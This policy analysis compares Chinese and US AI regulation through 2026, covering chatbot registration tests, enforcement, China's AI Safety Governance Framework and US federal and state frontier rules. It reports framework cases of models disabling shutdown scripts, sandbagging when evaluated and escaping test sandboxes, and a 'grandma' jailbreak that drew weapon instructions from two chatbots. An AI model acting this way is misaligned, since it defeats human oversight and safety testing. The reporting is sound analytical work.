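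*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, had predicted this in the spring, expecting legislators to keep adding AI provisions to existing laws, as they had done with the Cybersecurity Law. On November 3 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, again promised to speed up "basic and comprehensive" legislation but gave no date (Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026)).

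A government can regulate an industry heavily through narrow rules, so the missing law doesn't refute Sheehan or Tse. Sheehan describes this as a deliberate method, known as *xiao, kuai, ling*, or "small, fast, flexible". Agencies issue a rule on one problem, leave the details to technical standards that companies help to write, and reuse its tools in the next one.

A drawback of this method is that most of these rules rank below statutes, and Chinese law limits the fines that agencies can create on their own authority. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), the legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin defended issuing targeted rules first and a national law later. But they also wanted China to move its provisions on algorithm registration and security assessment into higher-level law within the next three to five years, to make them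 easier to enforce.

### Releasing a chatbot in China

Under the 2023 measures, a company that has trained a chatbot and wants to offer it to the Chinese public must assess and register it before launch. The practical details are in TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, and in GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that built on it and took effect in November 2025. Neither is formally compulsory, but officials judge applications by them, so an applicant who ignores them is unlikely to be approved.

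The start-up first checks its training data. Under TC260-003, it samples each source before collecting from it and must exclude any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. Once it has assembled the collection, staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must be acceptable. Software then checks at least a tenth of the collection, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

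TC260-003 lists 31 risks that make an item bad, grouped under five headings: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

The start-up then writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the chatbot and marks the answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. Sheehan also reports that 90% of answers must be "correct", and his examples of topics include "incitement to subvert state power" and age discrimination.

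TC260-003 uses two more sets of questions to prevent a developer from passing by making the chatbot refuse anything that sounds political. The start-up draws at least 300 questions from a set that the chatbot should refuse, and the chatbot must decline at least 95% of them. It draws another 300 from a set that the chatbot should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and the chatbot may decline no more than 5% of these. The limit on refusals may be why two of the chatbots that the China Media Project tested answered a question about Uyghur culture with praise for the government instead of declining.

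The start-up files its results with the provincial office of the CAC, which passes them on to Beijing, and it enters its algorithm in the registry. In the early days, according to Sheehan, some companies then waited several months for an answer. Baidu, China's largest search company, presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until the end of August. Other companies looked at the requirements and moved into industrial uses of AI instead.

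Besides registering, the start-up must label what the chatbot generates and keep a list of forbidden keywords up to date. If it later gives the chatbot a personality and markets it as a friend, the companion rules also apply.

Reading 4,000 samples and marking 1,000 answers might take a small team a few weeks. Cleaning an enormous dataset until it passes is probably a bigger burden, and so is not knowing when the regulator will reply, especially for a start-up running out of money. A company that builds its app on another company's registered model follows a shorter procedure.

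Some companies are exempt from all of these requirements. The 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can train, study and use a model internally, or sell access only to customers abroad, without registering it. The December 2025 draft of the companion rules also excluded in-house use and products for overseas users, as Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* noted. The final text also excludes customer service bots, work assistants, educational tools and research services if they don't involve continuing emotional interaction.

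These exemptions matter a great deal for frontier AI because the heaviest duties begin only when a company wants to offer a product to the Chinese public. A developer that only wants to train a stronger model does not yet face them. Whether the tests would catch severe risks in the models that undergo them is a separate question.

### Strict rules, lenient enforcement?

The CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. So although registration may burden companies, it has not kept the market small.

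The best-known enforcement figure, which Tse uses, comes from June 2025, when the CAC announced the removal of more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products. The count covered apps, agents and mini-programs, which are small apps that run inside a larger one such as WeChat. The CAC's targets included unregistered services, tools for digitally undressing people in photographs, and programs that cloned voices without consent. The removals probably protected people, but they are poor evidence of how the government treats its leading developers.

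Enforcement has increased since then. The University of Turku's survey describes wider campaigns against AI misuse and local action against unregistered services. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also found that enforcement intensified during 2026, and attributed this to the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. Some of this enforcement protects AI companies rather than restraining them. In February 2026 the market regulator publicised five cases of unfair competition, including action against people who had set up counterfeit websites for DeepSeek, a leading developer.

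The companion rules affected two large companies even before they came into force on July 15, 2026. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that in early July ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customised human-like agents in their Doubao and Qwen chatbots. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) specifies that users had created these agents themselves. Neither company had to be fined. They may have decided that policing every user's invented companion would cost more than the feature earned, but even then the rules led them to withdraw it.

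Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that China's approach is strategically lenient. In her view, the 2023 measures and similar local legislation offer the Chinese public little protection and mainly signal to companies and investors that the government supports growth. She thought this leniency could give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but could also lead to accidents that regulators would be too slow to prevent.

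The revisions to the draft of the 2023 measures support Zhang. The draft included fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. The CAC dropped both provisions and added the exemption for research and other work that never reaches the public. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) interpreted the revisions as a sign that regulators were willing to work with the technology sector while still supervising it.

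Sheehan agrees that enforcement has become easier on companies but explains it differently. When internet regulators began meeting companies about their algorithms in 2022, they had only a crude understanding of the technology. They have since spent years designing tests with developers and reading the results, and he thinks this has made them quicker and more reasonable. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether regulators have become more competent or more lenient. Knowing what share of applications fail would help, but the CAC publishes the services it has registered and not the applications it has rejected.

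The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Zhang's argument mostly weakens the claim that Chinese rules protect people. Sheehan claims that the rules impose more work on developers than anything the US government has seriously considered. Lenient punishment leaves most of that work in place, because a company that is never fined may still have spent months preparing its application.

An older objection is that the content of the Party's regulations is irrelevant because it can ignore them whenever it likes. Sheehan replied in 2023 that this reflects something true about the Party's power but overlooks the specific requirements, which change what companies build. The Party can also depart from its rules to spare a favoured company or to treat one much more harshly than any published rule would suggest, and a cautious company will prepare for the harsher treatment.

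### How Americans use the counterclaim

American politicians were citing Chinese regulation well before anyone used it to rebut the race argument. When Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic Senate majority leader, announced plans in 2023 to start regulating AI, he called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation". He presented China as a threat because it was regulating AI, and warned that the United States could not let its geopolitical adversary "write the rules of the road". Sheehan criticised him at the time for using Chinese rules as a political prop. Congress did not pass a general AI law in response.

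In September 2024, while California's governor was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, the Taipei Times column recommended that American regulators "take a leaf out of China's playbook". It proposed narrow laws against known risks and closer cooperation with industry on "far-off existential dangers". Those proposals support regulation, but not obviously SB 1047, which dealt with severe harms that had not happened yet.

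The counterclaim was used more pointedly against the race argument in 2026. When Trump withdrew his first AI order in May, a few hours before the signing ceremony, he told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Sheehan, who published his article the day after Trump signed the slimmer June version, expected opponents to cite China again whenever anyone tried to strengthen the order. He replied that China had largely caught up in AI during its four years of heavy regulation. He did not say that regulation had caused this, and he warned Washington against simply copying Beijing.

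Sheehan's reply answers Sacks's complaint, but not Bessent's claim that China would not pause. The fact that China regulates AI heavily also doesn't make its rules a good model. An American agency that graded chatbots on their loyalty to the political system would violate the First Amendment, and few advocates of AI regulation would want one. They tend to borrow from the parts of China's rules that have little to do with politics. For this reason, an article in Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, draws on the rules for AI companions. It argues that the United States should learn from China to treat emotional dependency as a risk for people of every age, ideally through a federal law. American states have mostly concentrated on children and suicide prevention.

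## Whether Chinese rules address severe risks or only political control

A Chinese company can pass every test for registering a chatbot without learning whether the model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus or would resist being switched off. People who hold the third position, that China's rules mainly protect the Party, base their argument on this gap. They accept that Chinese regulation is real and often strict, but they think its main purpose is to control information, data and social order, so nobody can judge how safe China is from advanced AI by counting its rules.

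### The case that control comes first

The China Media Project bases much of its case on the standard's list of 31 risks that companies must test for, which begins with violations of core socialist values. One of the bodies that drafted the standard helped write the sample questions sold with it, which give an idea of what counts as a violation. According to the China Media Project, the questions classify advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as a possible form of terrorism. Companies must update their own test questions at least once a month.

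The group also tested how well heavily regulated models resist dangerous requests. In late 2025 its researchers used the "grandma" trick, in which a user gets a chatbot to present forbidden instructions as something a grandmother might recite at bedtime. DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max both gave instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and the explosive Semtex, and Qwen included the temperature and acidity needed to grow the anthrax bacterium. The trick took about five minutes. OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts after they tried one of the same prompts, the China Media Project reports.

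This was an informal test of two models, and someone who has a recipe and knows the right temperature still needs a dangerous strain, equipment and skill to make a weapon. But the result is a reason not to treat the burden of Chinese regulation as a measure of safety. The researchers wrote in English, which doesn't excuse the failure, because the registration standard calls for test questions in every language that a service supports.

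Open-weight models are a harder test of China's priorities because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. The China Media Project found that Chinese companies and state-run industry associations knew about the problem and worked on it for most of 2025 without offering a concrete fix. A fix would probably make the models harder to obtain, but the government has promoted open source since its 2021 five-year plan, and Xi has promised to deepen open-source cooperation with other countries. The group therefore expects China to put development first whenever it conflicts with safety. It also cites the provincial governments that ignored environmental rules during China's boom decades, but that example concerns local enforcement in general and is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a handful of AI laboratories.

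Lee, who works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, sees a contest in China between control and speed, in which researchers who worry about severe risks have little power. The public can't easily help them. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) says the debate is quiet because of "control, not consent". If Wang is right, Chinese regulators face little outside pressure to adopt a safety duty that officials don't already want.

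The most radical version of the argument is that political control is itself a danger. The China Media Project points out that one Western list of catastrophic AI risks includes authoritarian governments using AI to manipulate information and shape public opinion. By that definition, a chatbot that follows China's content rules perfectly adds to the risk. This is a serious objection to copying Chinese rules, but it concerns how a state uses AI that follows instructions. It doesn't address whether China guards against AI systems that act against instructions or against terrorists who use AI.

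### Three editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese officials have published three editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a document that covers AI systems that copy themselves and seek power. A government that cared only about political content would have little reason to write about such systems. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, writes the framework under the direction of the CAC. It released the latest edition on September 14, 2026, at the opening of the country's annual cybersecurity week, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on 新华网, the state news agency's website.

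The document is not law. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare it to the US standards agency's voluntary AI guidance, but expect China to turn its version into technical standards much faster. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng calls the new edition a benchmark that regulators may use to supervise companies. A developer who ignores it may have to explain the decision to the agency that registers its chatbots.

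The first edition of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published in 2024, said no one could rule out a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control, a scenario the China Media Project (2024) highlighted at the time. The 2025 edition added that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence before it began to seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The new edition also made preventing loss of control a governing principle. In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" and counted humanity's long-term survival among the things the document aims to protect, China Daily reported.

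TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes a box of cases that the industry had already reported. Some models rewrote or disabled the script meant to shut them down and carried on with their task. Others recognised that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Still others broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The framework concludes that such behaviour could defeat human intervention and make safety tests unreliable.

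The previous edition recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The shutdown cases cast doubt on those remedies, and on some officials' confidence that the state could simply turn a model off. A switch protects people only if the model can't tamper with it and someone notices in time that it is needed.

The 2026 preface says AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help produce better AI systems and progress speeds up. TC260 warns that the speed and direction of this process could exceed what humans can predict and control, and calls for vigilance. This concern is much closer to the worries of American laboratories than anything in China's chatbot rules.

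The first edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework warned that AI could help malicious actors obtain knowledge about nuclear or biochemical weapons, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The second edition added missiles and warned that extremists might get the knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, which lets a model look things up in outside documents while it answers. It advised developers to keep sensitive weapons material out of the training data. That could reduce what a model knows, but it would do little to stop a model from finding the same material by searching.

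**Cyberattacks and agents.** The 2026 edition has far more about AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. TC260 gives them their own risk category and a nine-page appendix on managing them. It warns about stolen credentials, misunderstood goals, tampered tools and corrupted memories. Most of these are familiar security problems in a new setting, but TC260 also warns that an agent with a legitimate task might decide on its own to attack another system, and then carry out the attack. It also expects AI to let unskilled attackers launch complex attacks by describing them in ordinary language.

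The drafters want the strength of safety measures to match the level of risk. In 2025 they introduced a system that grades AI by what it is used for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it, and they kept that system in 2026. A program that writes menus for one restaurant would rank low on all three factors, while a capable agent running part of a national power grid would rank high. The system fits ordinary products better than unreleased frontier models. A laboratory's strongest model might have a few dozen users and no fixed purpose, which would lower its grade on two of the three factors, even though loss of control could begin with such a model.

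TC260 expects companies to build safety into every stage of a product, from design to retirement, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of the state radio broadcaster 央广网. A government researcher quoted there describes three layers of checking: companies assess themselves, outside parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, acknowledges in the same report that China urgently needs routine professional testing to detect poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' guardrails.

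The new edition also covers open-weight models. It acknowledges that users may remove a model's safeguards and that a developer can't repair every copy already downloaded. In an interview reprinted by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television presenter said the document draws red lines around downloading and using such models. Because the document is non-binding, those limits are hard to enforce against a company and even harder to enforce against an anonymous user in another country.

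Two other passages support the critics. TC260 calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), and in the same sentence makes preventing risks its starting point and ultimate aim. Chinese policy documents often pair development and safety like this, and the wording doesn't specify what a regulator should do when the two conflict. Under the broad meaning of *anquan*, the list of safety risks also includes foreign export controls that cut China off from chips and software.

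### Is it written for foreigners?

One could dismiss all this as diplomacy. According to the introduction in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), the first edition was meant to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments and others. TC260 publishes an official English version of each edition. The China Media Project found that an expert commentary accompanying the 2025 edition described it as a way to win international trust and help Chinese AI expand abroad.

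Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework's main audience is Chinese. The CAC presented the 2025 edition at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, when China launched a different AI initiative. Alibaba and Huawei helped to write it, along with government laboratories and universities. The first edition also led to practical work, and within four months TC260 had drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after releasing the second edition, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks.

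That history shows that the document matters inside China, but not that every part of it matters equally. Standards on labelling AI-generated content, a longstanding interest of the CAC, were among the first from the plan to take effect. Sheehan and Singer themselves expect political content to remain the main concern behind China's binding rules.

### Agents, spies and "human control"

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data and software vulnerabilities.

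The trade publication Forkast reports that developers must sort an agent's decisions into three groups: those only the user may take, those that need the user's permission, and those the agent may take alone. An agent that books business trips might compare flights on its own, ask before paying, and leave the traveller to agree to a visa declaration. In all three cases, the user keeps the right to know what the agent is doing and has the final say over it.

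This directly addresses one way of losing control, in which people hand over authority without noticing. It would do less about a model that conceals its actions, because users can't overrule a decision they never see. Its legal force is also uncertain. Forkast calls the text a regulation that mandates these rights, but the Straits Times calls it guidelines, which suggests it is weaker than the binding measures on chatbots. Forkast also connects it with "indigenous controllability", China's effort to rely on technology it controls, so "control" in the document covers both the user's authority over a machine and China's independence from foreign suppliers.

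Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put political security first among the risks of AI in an essay published on September 13, the day before TC260 released its new edition. He also warned that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, and named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. A major cyberattack is a severe risk, so his concerns extend beyond censorship. But that threat comes from foreign models, and a country can defend itself against those without testing its own.

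Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and he asked the authorities to watch both its intrinsic and its derivative risks. Those are two of the three categories in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which suggests that the experts' vocabulary has reached the Party's top leadership. The phrase about human control dates back to the science ministry's expert committee in 2021, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated it in 2023. Xi used it again in 2026, first in Shanghai and then on his visit to Washington. This shows that he still holds to the principle, but not which measures he would accept to enforce it.

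### How the concern reached state documents

In 2024, before most of these documents existed, Sheehan offered the main reply to the claim that Chinese rules address only political control. He argued that concern about severe risks had begun among elite scientists and was moving into official policy.

In China, Sheehan explained, academics fill the advisory bodies and often have more say in policy than company executives do, so scientists who are worried about AI can reach officials easily. His best example is Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Former students of Yao's elite programme at Tsinghua University have founded leading AI start-ups. In October 2023 he co-wrote a paper with the Western AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. They asked large technology companies to spend a third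 of their AI research budgets on safety. Another co-author, Xue Lan, chaired the government committee that had written the 2021 principle on human control.

Official steps followed quickly. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI at a summit in Britain. After the Party leadership called for AI oversight in July 2024, an op-ed in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, urged research into "frontier safety technology" and ways to keep large models controllable. An interviewee told the China Media Project that officials no longer saw AI governance mainly as a matter of public opinion to leave to the CAC.

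Sheehan was cautious about how much this proved. He noted that signing at Bletchley had no downside for China and kept it in the international talks, and that an official explanation of the 2024 decision mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations but not severe risks. Later evidence is stronger. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan has called the November 2026 warning in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

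An institution can take a risk seriously without ranking it first. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, once ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to AI Safety in China, it gave loss of control "medium-low priority" because the harm, though very severe, seemed unlikely soon. Data leaks by chatbots ranked higher. That order looks harder to defend after the incidents of 2026, and TC260's new edition treats uncontrolled behaviour by agents as a prominent risk.

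The desire for political control can also motivate frontier safety. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control. The Party, which doesn't tolerate an independent press, is unlikely to accept that. This motive is weaker for weapons that a foreign terrorist might build with a Chinese open-weight model, since they need not threaten the Party.

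### Proposals to make testing a duty

Two groups of Chinese legal experts have drafted national AI laws with provisions on frontier safety and special requirements for systems above a certain size, according to the talk *AI Policy in China*. Both drafts contain exemptions for open-source AI, which would leave out many of China's best models. The legislature has no general AI law on its schedule, so reformers have looked for existing measures to which the new duties could be added.

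China's emergency-response system could be one way to address severe AI risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Emergency Response Law, which divides the handling of any disaster into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response, and rebuilding. The paper focuses on disasters that would kill or injure at least dozens of people or do billions of dollars of damage. It proposes that regulators require every frontier developer to maintain a published safety framework that names dangerous capabilities, the tests for them, and the response if a test finds one.

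In the first phase, a developer would write the policy. It might set a threshold that a model crosses if it can guide a student without laboratory training through the production of a dangerous pathogen. The policy would then state which protections must follow, such as stronger security for the model's weights or a delay in release. In the second phase, the developer would test each new model at set intervals. If a model crossed the threshold, the developer would already know what to do, and the government would get a warning before a disaster.

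The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Chinese template for such a policy in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can stop further development or release. Its thresholds cover cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and it names existing question sets for testing a model's biological knowledge.

The government has taken some steps to prepare for AI emergencies. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China should set up technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. That September TC260 issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI, with four levels of severity and advice to monitor models' inputs and outputs automatically. Zhang and colleagues take such steps as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes. The guide supports that reading only in part, because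 its ten types of incident come from an existing cybersecurity standard and include many problems far less serious than a catastrophe.

Severe risks would be harder to test for than political content. A registration officer can assess a chatbot's answer about Taiwan by reading it, but measuring how much a model would help a would-be bioterrorist takes specialists and carefully designed trials. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind America's. But China has some of the necessary expertise. In November 2025, the research institute that had ranked loss of control so low reported tests of 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen. The tests measured, among other things, how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from the models. The institute rated two of them high-risk.

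The duty would also have to start earlier, because a model could steal resources or resist shutdown while its developer is still using it internally. Zhang and colleagues want precautions throughout research and development, which the CAC exempted in 2023.

Support for testing before release has since spread beyond a few academics. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment whenever the possible harm is widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set thresholds in advance and keep the means to take over or shut down a system. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation with close ties to the government, and the contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. They describe their conclusions as scholarly views that don't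 represent any institution or country. They also treat catastrophic risks as less urgent than crime, false information and failures of critical systems, because these three have already caused harm.

### Which severe risks carry a duty

| Severe risk | Where official texts name it | What guidance recommends | Binding duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 editions | Keep sensitive material out of training data | None specific; registration tests include questions on promoting terrorism |
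| Major cyberattacks | 2026 edition; Chen's essay | Monitor models, restrict agents' authority, prepare for emergencies | General provisions on AI risk in the Cybersecurity Law |
| Loss of control | All three editions; May 2026 agent guidelines | Leave final decisions to humans, build in ways to stop the system | None specific |
| Self-improving AI | 2026 edition; *Qiushi* | Pay attention to it | None specific |

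The China Media Project's position holds for the last column. China's binding rules require companies to test what a chatbot says to the public, but not what a frontier model could help a terrorist do or how it behaves when someone tries to stop it. The other columns show that Chinese officials also use the word "safety" for more than politics.

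## Whether China still regulates more than the United States

When Brian Tse compared the two countries' AI regulation in 2025, Trump had revoked Biden's AI order and no American law on frontier AI was in force. Sheehan published a similar comparison on June 3, 2026, the day after Trump signed a new order that was much less demanding of companies than Chinese rules are. Nine days later, the Commerce Department forced two leading American models off the market. California now has a frontier AI law in force, and laws in New York and Illinois will take effect in January 2027, so the comparison needs updating.

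### What the June order does

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was a response to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had said in April was exceptionally good at hacking. The order told agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models do well enough on it to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

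All of this is voluntary. The order expressly authorises no mandatory licence or permit, so a developer who ignores it breaks no law. The test for a covered frontier model is also narrow. It would exclude a model that could guide someone through growing a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already has voluntary agreements with major developers to test for the risks of biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

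The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warned that the order could leave gaps if big developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or 30 days was too short to find the dangers. So Sheehan's comparison was right on paper.

### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the move as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Americans lost access too, and the models were unavailable for a couple of weeks.

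On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the general public. The company said it did this at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. Sam Altman called it "bad news". On July 8 the administration approved a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events, together with the secret rules that followed in August, amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. The think tank opposes Trump on most subjects, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also spoke of a "de facto licensing regime", according to Fortune (2026). He predicted that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI had openly asked for licensing of powerful models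 in 2023.

The phrase fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, a finished product that waited 12 days for officials to agree to its general release. It is less clear that companies now need permission for every release. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and may have been afraid, but it may also have shared the government's worry about hacking. An ordinary licensing system also has published criteria, an application and a right of appeal, none of which existed here.

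Anthropic's case is also hard to generalise from because the Defense Department had been fighting the company since February and was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But it objects to leaving such decisions to a president who can make them in secret and could, for instance, give one political party early access to a new model before an election.

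The legal basis is weak as well. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even if the technology never leaves the country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls this a strained way to restrict a chatbot, partly because the regulator has said that potential access to outputs that don't exist yet isn't a release. The Commerce Department might instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights was to come from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

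An article in Just Security argues that courts would immediately block any mandatory permit system that no statute authorizes. That may be right, but a company could still lose weeks of sales before winning in court.

### The unpublished rules

On August 4, White House staff showed AI companies the final version of the voluntary arrangement that the June order had asked for. They did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, and uninvited companies had to guess at its contents.

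Axios's *Scoop* (2026) gives some details from sources briefed on the meetings. A covered model is closed, with weights its developer keeps private, and has state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The document doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. For the 30-day review, it calls for limits on employees' access to the model, high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies carry out the review and encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

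A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, reported that the document contained no process for telling the public about incidents that advanced models cause before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face. One source summed up the definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean".

Protect Democracy, a group that opposes abuses of presidential power, sued in September to obtain the text (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It was still secret on October 13 (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised Trump independent audits in September, but the promise is only "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

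### California, New York and Illinois

The state laws are public, and companies can't opt out of them.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, address them, and manage the risks of using a model internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

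Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and as amended it closely resembles the California law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in January 2027. Its most distinctive requirement, independent audits of frontier models, begins in January 2028.

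These laws have weak points. Developers write their own thresholds, so a developer that sets them too high can comply fully and still release a dangerous model. A limit based on training computation can also miss a capable, efficiently trained model. Axios reported that the state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face. California's wording helps explain why, since it counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

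### Could Washington cancel the state laws?

The federal government has spent a year trying to override state AI laws without passing a statute. Besides creating the Justice Department task force, Trump's December 2025 order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

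ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly passing the AI rules Trump had warned them against. Colorado is a partial exception. After xAI and the Justice Department sued over its 2024 AI law, the state replaced it in May with one that relies on notices to the public. EPIC complained that many safety and testing requirements had been removed. Colorado replaced the law before any court had ruled, so the pressure may have worked even though the legal theory was untested.

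A federal statute would be a much bigger threat to the state laws. In June two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three frontier laws. On November 19 Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that states could keep stricter ones. That version will have a better chance in the House after Democrats take over in January, but it would also need to pass the Senate and get either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

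At a debate on December 1, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, a Republican, objected to any three-year ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wanted one national standard for companies to follow. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that all the panellists agreed AI needs more oversight. At least one frontier developer wants to keep much of what the states have done. Its June blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) annotated, would write the three state laws into federal law before overriding the states.

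In early December Congress had passed none of these proposals, and California's law was still in force.

### The two countries side by side

| | China | US federal government | US state frontier laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before release | Registration, for services offered to the Chinese public | Not required by law, but officials delayed one release and forced a withdrawal in 2026 | Not required |
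| What is tested | Training data and answers, mostly for forbidden or harmful content | Cyber capabilities; biological and chemical risks under separate voluntary agreements | Catastrophic risks, by methods the developer chooses |
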